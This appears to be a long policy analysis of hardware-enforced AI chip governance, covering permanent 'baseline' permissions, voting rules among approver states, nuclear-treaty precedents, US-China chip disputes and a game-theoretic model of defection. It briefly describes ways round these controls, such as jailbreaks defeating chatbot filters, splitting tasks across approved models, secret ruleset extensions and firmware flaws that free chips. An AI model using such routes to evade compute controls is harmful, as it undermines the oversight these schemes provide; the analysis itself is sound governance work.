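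Later training and better tools can make an approved model more capable. Epoch AI's newsletter cites a 2023 analysis by Davidson and others, which found that individual techniques of this kind usually improved a model by the same amount as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. A signed workload would block the techniques that change the weights, but someone could still use any computer to run a separate program that breaks a task into steps, sends each step to the approved model as ordinary text, and combines the answers.

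Safeguards would be harder to maintain in a baseline than in a chatbot that a company runs itself. Users have repeatedly found prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get chatbots to answer requests their developers meant to block. A company that runs its own chatbot can change the filters when it learns of a new jailbreak. The approvers could sign a corrected version for the baseline, but the old version's signature would still be valid, so anyone who wanted the weaker filter could keep using it.

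### Could dangerous actors get the computing anyway?

Petrie and colleagues reply that dangerous actors can get small amounts of computing power outside the scheme anyway. Aarne and Petrie think one likely source is the large stock of older data-centre chips that would remain when the scheme began, since even a careful census would miss some. Another is consumer graphics cards, which they expect governments to exempt. The best of these are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre chips.

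This reply works when one small cluster is enough to do the harm. If a terrorist group needs 16 chips to run a published model and can buy 16 ungoverned ones, a stricter baseline would not stop it. But the existence of some ungoverned chips does not make governed computing harmless at every scale. Suppose there are 10 million governed chips and 100,000 ungoverned ones. A project that needs 16,000 chips in small clusters would have to obtain 16% of all the ungoverned chips, which would be expensive and hard to hide. The same project would need only 0.16% of the governed chips, and could perhaps rent them from ordinary cloud companies. Governed chips running under the baseline would then supply most of the computing for large projects made up of small jobs.

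The reply is even weaker for a government. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors to notice quickly if a government or a major company used consumer cards on a large scale. They would have less reason to notice a government using data-centre chips it already owned, since each chip would be running legally on its baseline and the government would not need to smuggle or stockpile anything.

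At first, nearly all the world's chips would be ungoverned, so a baseline would add very little to what dangerous actors could obtain. The baseline would matter more as older chips failed and governed ones replaced them. This is awkward for a permanent rule, because the approvers would set the limit when the argument for a generous one was strongest. Consumer cards would still provide computing for small projects, but they are inconvenient for the largest models. A 1-terabyte model would need at least 32 cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each.

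Aarne and Petrie also argue that malicious actors with a few consumer cards would be unlikely to obtain the weights of powerful models, provided the scheme protected those weights. The open-weight models of 2026 weaken this argument, since the weights of powerful models now become public within months. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even small amounts of computing might pose a serious threat. In that case, they think it would probably be impractical to recall the consumer cards already sold, and governments would have to rely on law enforcement and intelligence agencies, helped by AI.

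They also reply that better methods help large training runs too, so whoever has the most compute should stay ahead and can use the stronger models to defend against threats from weaker ones. The international rules would then need to govern only the frontier as it moves. This has some support from Mertens and colleagues, who attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models in their data to training compute. But capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, according to Epoch AI's newsletter.

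Staying ahead helps only if defenders have time to use their advantage. If a frontier model finds a flaw in widely used software four months before an open-weight model can, the software's owners may be able to fix it in that time. But four months would be far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen, so defenders would need a longer lead or protection they had prepared in advance.

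The defence argument also assumes that frontier development continues. If the approvers paused it, or if talks failed and every chip returned to its baseline, the largest training runs would stop while owners of small clusters kept improving their methods. Defenders with enough licensed or approved chips could still run the existing frontier models, but nobody could train stronger ones on governed hardware, so small models would gradually catch up. Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few months would need restrictions on AI research as well as on chips, and a baseline could not enforce the research restrictions.

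### Could the permission shrink over time?

The baseline could tighten on a schedule that buyers know in advance. To keep a cluster's training ability constant while methods improved threefold a year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to 5 after one year and to 1 after two. By the third year, one chip at full speed would exceed the limit, so the schedule would have to restrict chip speed as well. If methods improved sixfold a year, that point would come by the second year.

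Such a schedule would destroy most of what owners wanted to protect. A hospital that used 16 chips to run one model would have to stop running it within a year, although neither the model nor its use had changed. Halving the limit every two years would disrupt owners less, but with threefold yearly progress a cluster's ability would still roughly double each year. The approvers would also have to choose the schedule before knowing how fast AI would progress. They could reserve the right to postpone a reduction but not to bring one forward. This would avoid needless cuts if progress were slow, but owners who depended on a postponement would again need the approvers' signatures.

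A memory limit would restrict powerful models more than small-scale work in general. With a limit of 500 gigabytes per cluster, a 1-terabyte model would no longer fit unless someone compressed its weights. Owners would lose access to the best open models, and the protection would weaken as developers made smaller models more capable.

Alternatively, the permission could expire at the end of a chip's working life, when the chip would lock down. New chips would come with a baseline based on the latest evidence. If manufacturers sold a design for two years and each chip worked for five, the last chips would retire seven years after the approvers wrote the baseline. With threefold progress each year, a year of training on one cluster would by then be worth about 4.4 × 10^26 of today's FLOP. Expiry would therefore limit the damage from a poor choice but not prevent it.

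Expiry would affect most owners little if it came after they had planned to replace their chips. It would be harder on people who buy used chips. Expiry would also make the baseline a promise about existing hardware rather than a permanent right, since the approvers could write a stricter version for the next generation. A state that could not make its own chips would still have several years to find another supplier or negotiate, which is much better than losing its computing power when a three-month ruleset expires.

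The approvers might sign a particular model for five years instead of permanently. They could renew the approval if nobody had found a serious danger. If they refused, the owner would have had years to prepare. But whoever controlled the renewals would gain power over services that depended on that model.

They could also reserve permanent approval for models whose weights had been public for at least two years. By then, many people would have searched for hidden abilities and ways around the safeguards, and small groups could already run the model on ungoverned hardware. Permanent approval would still add some risk, because people could run the model on far more chips. Owners would have a chatbot that no foreign government could switch off, but it would always be at least two years old, so it might be of little use to a company competing with users of the newest models.

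## How would states agree on the baseline and on later rules?

States would agree on the baseline once, before the chips left the factory, and could hardly change it afterwards. They would vote on the ruleset perhaps every three months for as long as the chips worked. They could reconsider the baseline when a new chip was designed, but only for chips not yet made.

The two decisions affect each other. If a vote on the ruleset fails and the current rules expire, every chip reverts to the baseline. So when states negotiate the baseline, they are also negotiating how much pressure other states can put on them later.

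### Unanimity or k-of-n voting

In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, the approvers are a few major states or blocs. All must sign, so each has a veto. No state can use the rules to pursue its own political aims, and a new restriction passes only if all the approvers think the danger justifies it.

Aarne and Petrie see two drawbacks to unanimity, which both get worse as the number of approvers grows. Negotiations take longer, and the rules can be only as strict as the approver most willing to take risks will accept. Unanimity also makes the system depend on every key. If one government lost its key or collapsed in a civil war, the others could not change the rules.

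The main alternative is a *k*-of-*n* rule, under which a change needs at least *k* of *n* votes. As with operating licences, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to block it. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, four refusals block it, but three do not, because the other seven votes can still pass it. Aarne and Petrie say that a state needs *n* − *k* votes for a veto, which is one too few.

| Votes needed, out of 10 | Votes that block a change | Largest minority that the others can overrule |
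|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

States could have different numbers of votes. Suppose two leading AI powers have four votes each and all other states share two. If a change needs seven votes, either power can block it alone. But the two powers together have eight votes, so they can pass any rule over the other states' objections. Raising the requirement to nine would let the other states block changes too, provided they voted together. The system would then work like unanimity among three approvers.

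Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a coalition could act against a state that lacks the votes to block it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the coalition might do this because of a political quarrel, or to force a leading developer to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto. They add that some might welcome a majority's power over a single state, because it could stop that state from becoming too powerful. A government might accept such a rule if it did not know whether its own state or another would become dominant. This would favour an early agreement, since governments will probably become surer of their relative positions as AI develops.

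The voting rule can vary with the decision, as Petrie and Aarne propose for large and small updates. States could require unanimity for the baseline, which is almost impossible to correct, and fewer votes for a ruleset that expires after three months. They could also let a small group of approvers sign an emergency restriction that lapsed after two weeks unless the others confirmed it. Emergency restrictions would work only if rulesets already had short lifetimes, because an owner could ignore the update until the current rules expired.

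### The baseline as the outcome of failed talks

Suppose three blocs must all sign each ruleset. An agreement is worth 10 to each bloc, lockdown is worth 0, and the baseline is worth 6 because most ordinary services keep running. These invented numbers illustrate how the baseline changes the bargaining.

One bloc threatens not to sign unless the other two give it something, such as a trade concession. Each of those two will make concessions worth up to what it would lose if the talks failed.

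| | If failure means lockdown | If failure means the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Each bloc's outcome after failed talks | 0 | 6 |
| Each bloc's loss compared with agreement | 10 | 4 |
| Most that one bloc could demand from the other two together | 20 | 8 |

The baseline makes the threat much weaker, because the other blocs can refuse the demand and still keep over half of the agreement's value. But the bloc that refuses to sign also loses less, 4 instead of 10, so it may be more willing to let the talks fail. With a baseline, failed talks would therefore do less harm but probably happen more often.

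The baseline may be worth more to some blocs than to others. Suppose it is worth 9 to bloc A, which mainly runs chatbots, 3 to bloc B, which has most of the frontier laboratories, and 6 to bloc C, for a total of 18. If an agreement on later rules raises the total to 30 and the blocs share the gain of 12 equally, A ends up with 13, B with 7 and C with 10. If the baseline were instead a lockdown, all three would start from 0 and an equal split would give each of them 10. Bloc B would therefore get 3 less in every later bargain than it would under lockdown, so it is likely to resist this baseline or ask for compensation in advance.

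A baseline also protects a state that the others can outvote. Suppose any two blocs can pass a ruleset, and A and B pass one that is worth only 3 to C. C has to install the new ruleset if the alternative is lockdown, but can decline it if the alternative is a baseline worth 6. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would make *k*-of-*n* voting easier to accept for this reason. But they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and C would be shut out for as long as it stayed on the baseline.

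Research on public budgets supports the idea that a bad fall-back gives power to whoever writes the proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a level fixed by law, called the reversion point, such as zero or the previous year's budget. The official wants the largest budget that will pass. The worse the reversion point is for the voters, the larger the budget they will approve to avoid it.

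Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is nearly useless, voters approve a new one so expensive that they would all have preferred a cheaper one. The better the old bridge is, the less they will spend on a new one, and if it is good enough they approve none. Lockdown resembles the nearly useless bridge, because the other states would sign a new ruleset to keep their chips running, even if the state that drafted it, perhaps because it has the most technical expertise, had filled it with terms that favour its own companies.

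Romer and Rosenthal also discuss proposals in the US Congress to review federal programmes from zero every five years. Supporters hoped to end wasteful programmes, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that the threat of a zero budget could instead strengthen the agencies, because most legislators would not let an important programme stop. A ruleset that expires every three months creates the same threat much more often.

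Their model is simpler than a negotiation between states. It has one proposer, one majority vote and no coalitions, whereas a state asked to approve a bad draft could respond with its own. The 1978 paper also proposes an empirical test but gives no results. The test would use school districts in Oregon, where the amount a district could spend without a vote depended on its finances in 1916. The paper predicts that districts with a low allowance would end up spending more.

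### When a generous baseline weakens the pressure to agree

The same model shows that a generous baseline could make later rules harder to agree on. States that are comfortable on the baseline may reject restrictions that the world needs, just as voters whose old bridge is still good reject the new one.

Suppose researchers discover a new danger and the blocs draft a stricter ruleset. It is worth 10 each to A and B but only 5 to C, which would have to give up a profitable line of work. C will sign if failure to agree means lockdown, which is worth 0, but not if it means a baseline worth 6 to each bloc. If C refuses, the three blocs get 18 in total instead of 25.

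A and B could pay C to sign, since they would each gain 4 from the agreement and C needs only slightly more than 1. But this would reward C for holding out, and other states might then hold out too. If the baseline were worth 9 to each bloc, the three would have a total of 27 if talks failed. That is more than the agreement is worth to them combined, so no payment could make all three prefer to sign.

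How dangerous C's refusal to sign would be depends on whether the baseline permits the work that needs restricting. If the danger comes from very large training runs, the baseline blocks them even if talks fail, so C's refusal costs everyone money but does not leave the danger in place. If the danger comes from small protein models, the baseline lets owners keep training them, so C can block the restriction without giving up any of the work it was meant to stop.

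### Extending the current rules instead

Aarne and Petrie describe another way to avoid lockdown. If the approvers cannot agree on a new ruleset, some of them can sign an extension of the current one. All work, including frontier training, then continues, so a failed negotiation does even less immediate damage than it would with a baseline. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the current ruleset becomes the reversion point, like last year's budget staying in force when a new one is not approved.

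An extension also puts less pressure on states to agree. A state that likes the old rules loses nothing by rejecting stricter ones if it can get enough signatures for an extension. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the simplest version might need only one signature, or that the system could require a majority.

A state could abuse extensions if they required too few signatures. Suppose three approvers agree on a stricter version 8 after learning of a new danger, but one signature is enough to extend version 7. One approver could sign version 8 publicly and secretly sign an extension of version 7 for some of its own data centres. The chips there never receive version 8 and cannot detect that it exists, so they keep running under the old rules while the other states follow the new ones.

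Requiring more signatures makes it harder for a cheating state to arrange an extension in secret, because it needs accomplices, but it also makes an honest extension easier to block. If an extension needs *e* of *n* signatures, *e* approvers can arrange one in secret and *n* − *e* + 1 can prevent one. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. With five approvers and three required signatures, either kind of abuse takes three approvers.

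With only three approvers, a majority is two, so two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might want a group to have this power, for instance to make the third state share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules.

If the chips had a baseline, refusing an extension would do less harm, so the approvers could require more signatures to grant one, such as four of five. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a baseline covering most uses other than research could make extensions unnecessary. Such a baseline would suit a chatbot company, but a laboratory would still have to stop a large training run every time the talks overran by a week.

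Other states could also make secret extensions easier to detect by asking for attestations that show which version each chip has loaded, though a government could claim that the chips on the old version had gone missing.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor. This device would give every update and extension a serial number or time stamp, keep a record of what it had signed, and refuse to sign anything that conflicted with that record. They leave the details to further research. The method would work only if the key had never existed outside the device, since a government with a copy could sign anything.

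Chips could also reject an extension unless it came with proof that someone had submitted it to a public log. Some web browsers require such proof for a website's certificate, which helps the site's owner notice a certificate issued in secret. But whoever ran the log could block an extension by refusing to record it, so the states would have to decide how many logs to accept, which is the same problem as deciding how many signatures to require.

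A simpler safeguard would be to allow each ruleset only one extension, of perhaps 30 days. This would give negotiators time to finish, and a secret extension would be useful only briefly. When the extension ended, every chip would return to the baseline.

### The case for keeping a full veto

Some designers might prefer to let every major state keep the power to stop the system because, as Aarne and Petrie argue, frontier research could affect everyone. That power is easier to defend if a baseline covers ordinary services but not research, because a state that refused to sign would then halt research without also shutting down services that hospitals use.

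Which state gains most from a veto depends on what happens when the approvers can't agree on new rules. If they can easily extend the old rules, a state that is less worried about the risks can block stricter rules and keep working under the old ones. This fits Aarne and Petrie's warning that the most risk-tolerant approver dominates under unanimity. But if the old rules expire and the baseline excludes frontier research, a state that blocks stricter rules also ends its own frontier research. A more cautious state can then demand strict rules, because it minds a halt less.

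A state could use its veto for reasons other than safety. If it were falling behind in AI, it could block a safe ruleset to slow its rivals, or demand concessions over territory or trade in return for its signature. If it had also secretly freed its own chips from the rules, the baseline would still let the other states use small clusters and approved services, but they would be at a severe disadvantage in research.

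Every additional veto also makes a halt more likely. Suppose each approver has a 5% chance of rejecting a ruleset, independently of the others. With three approvers, about 14% of votes fail. If they vote four times a year, there is a 46% chance of at least one failure in the first year. With ten approvers, 40% of votes fail. If only seven of the ten had to approve, about 0.1% would fail. Real refusals would not be independent, because allies tend to vote together and a dispute can affect several states at once. Still, a full veto seems practical only for a very small group, unless the members are willing to spend a lot of time under the baseline ruleset.

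### Who should negotiate the baseline?

Approvers can veto a new ruleset by refusing to sign it, but other states would depend on the baseline for protection. If the approvers wrote the baseline by themselves, the states that needed it most would have no say in it.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. The group would need its own voting rule. If it had 20 members and decided by majority, any 11 could use the group's signature, and the other nine would have only the baseline to protect them. If all 20 had to agree, any one of them could block the ruleset for the whole world, and a state with very few AI chips would lose almost nothing by doing so.

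Smaller states could have separate rights over the baseline. For example, the agreement could require two-thirds of all participating states to consent to the baseline, and leave later rulesets to the approvers. This would slow the first negotiation but not the updates. Some smaller states would have considerable bargaining power anyway. Aarne and Petrie noted in 2025 that no country could make frontier chips on its own. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to ASML, whose machines the leading chipmakers depend on.

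States would want different baselines. A country without frontier laboratories would probably want a generous size limit for small clusters, so that they could run the open-weight models it already uses. A state with millions of chips would gain far more from the same limit than a state with a few thousand, because the baseline restricts the size of clusters but not their number. A state worried about terrorism might instead want small clusters restricted and a long list of approved models.

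Chip owners know things that negotiators might not, such as that a bandwidth cap suited to chatbots would shut down a video service. Owners could test a draft baseline on real workloads to help find mistakes while they were still easy to fix, before manufacturers built the baseline into millions of chips.

Whether owners should have votes is a harder question. Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might be powerful enough to negotiate votes in a *k*-of-*n* system. Such a company would have a commercial interest in loose rules, and its home government might be able to dictate its vote, in effect gaining an extra one. Universities and hospitals would lack that bargaining power. Publishing the draft for all kinds of owners to test and criticise would provide most of the benefit of their knowledge without giving the largest companies a share of the authority.

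### The right to peaceful nuclear energy

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest well-known precedent for a permanent permission inside a system of restrictions. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV protects their "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets out.

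Governments have argued for decades about whether this right includes uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. Article IV neither specifically recognises a right to enrich nor explicitly prohibits enrichment (Pandey, 2026, *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right'*). During the original negotiations, some states asked for explicit recognition of the whole fuel cycle, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*.

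Goldston (2025) reports in *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?* that most members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, think the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) includes enrichment. Arms Control Law's *Scope, Meaning and Juridical Implication of the NPT Article IV(1) Inalienable Right* (2013) defends this reading and applies the right to every stage of the fuel cycle. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025) reject it in *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*. Opponents can point out that Article IV protects only activities that comply with the treaty's ban on making weapons. Iran Watch's *Iran Has No 'Inalienable' Right to Uranium Enrichment* adds that the United States has long interpreted "manufacture" in that ban to cover all weapons-related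 development, including making and testing components.

The disagreement is now part of a war. The United States wanted a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity before it would end the fighting, according to *Exclusive-In interview, US Vice President Vance says Iran must cut enrichment* (Bogage, 6 October 2026). An Iranian official called US recognition of Iran's right to enrich a "red line", according to Mint's *'not a single gram of enriched uranium will leave Iran'*.

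A baseline could not be as vague as Article IV, because engineers would have to program a number into the chip even if the agreement said only that every state may use "small clusters". The states would therefore have to agree on that number before production started. This would prevent decades of argument about what the words mean, but it would also make agreement harder to reach, since states that disagree can often sign a vague text and argue later. Some vagueness might remain in the list of approved workloads if the agreement promised approval for "safe" models without defining safety.

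A baseline would also be less conditional than the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that uses enrichment to build a bomb is no longer exercising that right. A chip cannot detect its owner's intent, so it would still allow small clusters for an owner who was using them to design a weapon. States that accepted a generous right in the treaty might therefore reasonably want a narrower one on a chip.

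A baseline would keep a chip running when other states refused to renew its rules, but those states could still impose sanctions, stop selling new chips or bomb the data centre. Similarly, Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not prevent the United States and Israel from attacking Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. Article IV does include a promise to share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible, whereas a baseline by itself would not help a state that had no chips.

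The nuclear treaty also uses different voting rules for different decisions. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including every recognised nuclear power and every member of the IAEA's governing board. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it. The treaty was initially set to last 25 years, after which a simple majority alone could extend it, and in 1995 the parties made it permanent.

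Since then, the parties have had no expiry date to force them to agree at their review conferences. The latest conference, held in May, operated by consensus and failed, as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) describe in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Its president said that a very important reason was a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the paragraph, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, an American delegate accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage". The president, however, said that no single state had blocked the text, because he had never put it to a decision.

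The latest review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to fail. The wars in Ukraine and Iran were probably a larger obstacle than the consensus rule. But the treaty stays in force when these conferences fail, so no state loses anything immediately by refusing to compromise. Many states without nuclear weapons wanted the nuclear powers to commit to new disarmament talks, but they could not make the treaty's renewal depend on it because the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995. If approvers extended an AI ruleset indefinitely, they would give up the same source of pressure.

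## Would a baseline make states more willing to join and stay?

States already suspect one another of hiding controls in AI chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, a less advanced chip the company sold in China. The regulator's reasons, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), were that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

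The regulator does not appear to have published any findings. By mid-August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The United States still allows Nvidia to sell the H20 and the more powerful H200 to vetted Chinese buyers. But Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. China has also restricted imports of the H200 while encouraging its companies to use domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Industrial policy may explain these restrictions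 just as well as fear of a remote shutdown does, so they are weak evidence of how much China would value a guarantee against one.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer denied that the company's chips had a kill switch and argued that building one in would help hackers. He cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have serious flaws. Part of his argument applies to flexHEGs even though their design would be public, because anyone who could block the renewals could shut down other people's chips. With a baseline, blocking renewals would stop only the jobs that exceed the baseline's limits.

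Nvidia has changed its position on tracking, though not on shutdown. In December 2025 it launched optional location software for data centres and repeated that there was no kill switch, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require its location-checking tool at all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. A foreign buyer could reasonably wonder which other controls Nvidia might make compulsory after the purchase.

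American law may soon require tracking too. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The draft would allow tracking methods including data centre inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The American chip industry's association called the requirements potentially infeasible in March 2026, but Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them.

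The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last senator whose agreement was needed approved adding it to the final version of the annual defence bill, but Congress still had to pass that bill. Published descriptions of the Act do not include a requirement that chips refuse work, but Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a press report that the 2025 bill left room for later measures, including remote kill switches.

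A baseline would address only part of China's complaint. It would limit how far anyone could shut down a chip, but a chip running on its baseline could still report its location. China would also need a way to check that the chips really had the baseline, since they would come from a company it already suspects.

### Where American and Chinese talks stand

Enforced rules for chips do not seem to be on the agenda of US-China talks. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). VOA (2026) reported that officials had discussed using an emergency mechanism to notify each other of serious AI incidents, but that it was not yet working in the week of the November Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. At the summit, they planned to discuss how to warn each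 other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a broader statement reported by China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither commitment depends on special chips. The two governments still disagreed about AI chips and export controls after the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

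Trump also told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation and offered to help developing countries develop AI. His position is closer to a shared system, but supporting cooperation does not mean he would accept chips that a foreign government could restrict. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

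So agreeing on a baseline would not be enough to complete a treaty. The talks could still lead towards one if incident warnings and shared tests gave each government some experience of checking the other's claims.

### What different states would gain

A state that imports all its chips would benefit most from a baseline, but only if its chips would lock down without one. If Nvidia's assurances are true, nobody can remotely stop the chips on sale today, so even a flexHEG with a generous baseline would give its owner less control than an ordinary chip. An importer might still accept the flexHEG because the exporting states refused to sell anything else, or because the same rules would restrain more powerful states.

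The importer would then keep its basic services if a supplier turned hostile and refused to renew the rules. But a hostile supplier could also stop selling new chips, and a baseline would not help buyers obtain them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers more likely than other countries to let chips reach forbidden buyers. An executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced a new layer of checks.

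A baseline would slow an importer's loss of computing power if a supplier stopped selling to it. If the importer's chips last five years and it replaces a fifth of them each year, it would still have three-fifths of its chips two years after sales stopped. If chips instead locked down when their three-month rulesets expired, it could lose the use of all of them within three months. Two years might be enough to find another supplier or settle the dispute.

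Some importers may prefer to rely on alliances. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from economic coercion, according to VOA. A state that trusts its supplier this much might not pay extra for a baseline. China's foreign ministry criticised closed groups in response. A state outside such a group has more reason to want a guarantee that does not depend on the supplier's goodwill. However, that state also has less influence over what the chips contain.

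Major powers have a different problem, because the baseline covers the computing they would be least reluctant to give up. Aarne and Petrie doubt that these states would indefinitely accept being unable to do frontier research, and Bessent's remarks after the summit support this. He described the American lead in AI as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this would see halting its own frontier training as a security risk unless it was sure its rival had stopped too.

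States that make chips can also leave an agreement by producing unrestricted ones, though not quickly. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in building its own supply of AI chips, though he had an interest in saying so. Another measure in the American defence bill, the Match Act, would make it harder for China to buy the equipment it needs to catch up. The United States also depends on foreign factories and equipment, so it could not leave quickly unless several other governments helped or had prepared with it.

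A baseline would make states less afraid to join, but it would also make leaving easier. Suppose a state openly started building unrestricted chips and the other approvers responded by refusing to renew its rules. Under lockdown, its existing data centres would stop long before the new chips were ready. With a baseline, its hospitals and banks could keep using the old chips throughout the changeover. States without a chip industry could not leave this way, so the rules could bind them for longer than they bind the states that wrote them.

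### When breaking the agreement pays

In an appendix to their report, Aarne and Petrie use a simple model from game theory to find out when an agreement would last. Two rival powers have agreed to limit their AI development. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly break it, which Aarne and Petrie call defecting. Once a state catches the other defecting, the agreement collapses and both race to develop AI. The model uses four quantities:

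- *U*(C) is the value to a state of the agreement continuing, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.
- *U*(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If it is 1.5, the state values winning 50% more than the agreement.
- *P*(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a destructive war or the loss of control over AI.
- *P*(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it defects first. It is close to 0.5 if the rivals are evenly matched and the cheated state notices at once. It is higher if the defector can build up a lead.

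Losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth 0, so the expected value of defecting is *U*(W) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(W|D). As long as this is below 1, each state does better by keeping to the agreement, provided it expects the other to do the same.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, *U*(W) = 1.5 and *P*(doom) = 0.1, so the agreement is stable if *P*(W|D) is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. They think a flexHEG system could plausibly detect cheating fast enough to keep the defector's chance of winning below that.

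Both inputs are judgements. *U*(W) would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and other resources in proportion to the amount, but close to 1 if they mainly wanted to keep what they had. For *P*(doom), Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They double this because the researchers' answers allowed for the possibility that states would cooperate, and probably left out disasters such as a war between great powers.

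They also give a condition under which a race is so dangerous that even a state certain to win should not start one. They write it as *P*(doom) > 1/*U*(W), which is a slip. For a state certain to win, *P*(W|D) is 1, so defecting is worth *U*(W) × (1 − *P*(doom)). This is below 1 when

*P*(doom) > 1 − 1/*U*(W).

With *U*(W) = 1.5, the risk must exceed one-third for the agreement to be stable, not two-thirds as the printed formula gives. The two formulas agree when *U*(W) is 2, and above that the printed one is too optimistic. For example, if winning were worth 4 and *P*(doom) were 0.3, the agreement would be stable under the printed formula, although a state certain to win could expect 2.8 from defecting.

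The value of winning matters more than the risk in this range. Halving *P*(doom) to 0.05 lowers the limit on *P*(W|D) only from 0.74 to 0.70, but doubling *U*(W) to 3 lowers it to 0.37. Evenly matched rivals would each have about a 0.5 chance of winning an open race, which is above 0.37. Both would therefore gain by defecting even if the other noticed immediately, and a baseline could not save the agreement.

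The decision to join works the same way, except that one state may start ahead. A leader with an 80% chance of winning an open race would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing and would stay out. It would join if it put *P*(doom) above about 17%. Alternatively, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state that is behind could offer concessions. In this example, the concessions would have to make the agreement worth at least 8% more to the leader.

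### One state escapes the rules

Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly dangerous case in which an approver frees its own chips from the rules and then refuses to sign the updates everyone else's chips need. Suppose states A, B and C must all sign each ruleset, which lasts 90 days. A finds a firmware flaw that lets its chips run anything, and it secretly starts a forbidden training run. When the ruleset comes up for renewal, A says it dislikes the draft and refuses to sign. When the old ruleset expires, the chips in B and C lock down while A keeps training.

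B and C may not know that A has cheated, because states also refuse to sign for ordinary bargaining reasons. If two of the three approvers could extend the old ruleset, the chips in B and C would keep working, but they would still be subject to limits that A was ignoring.

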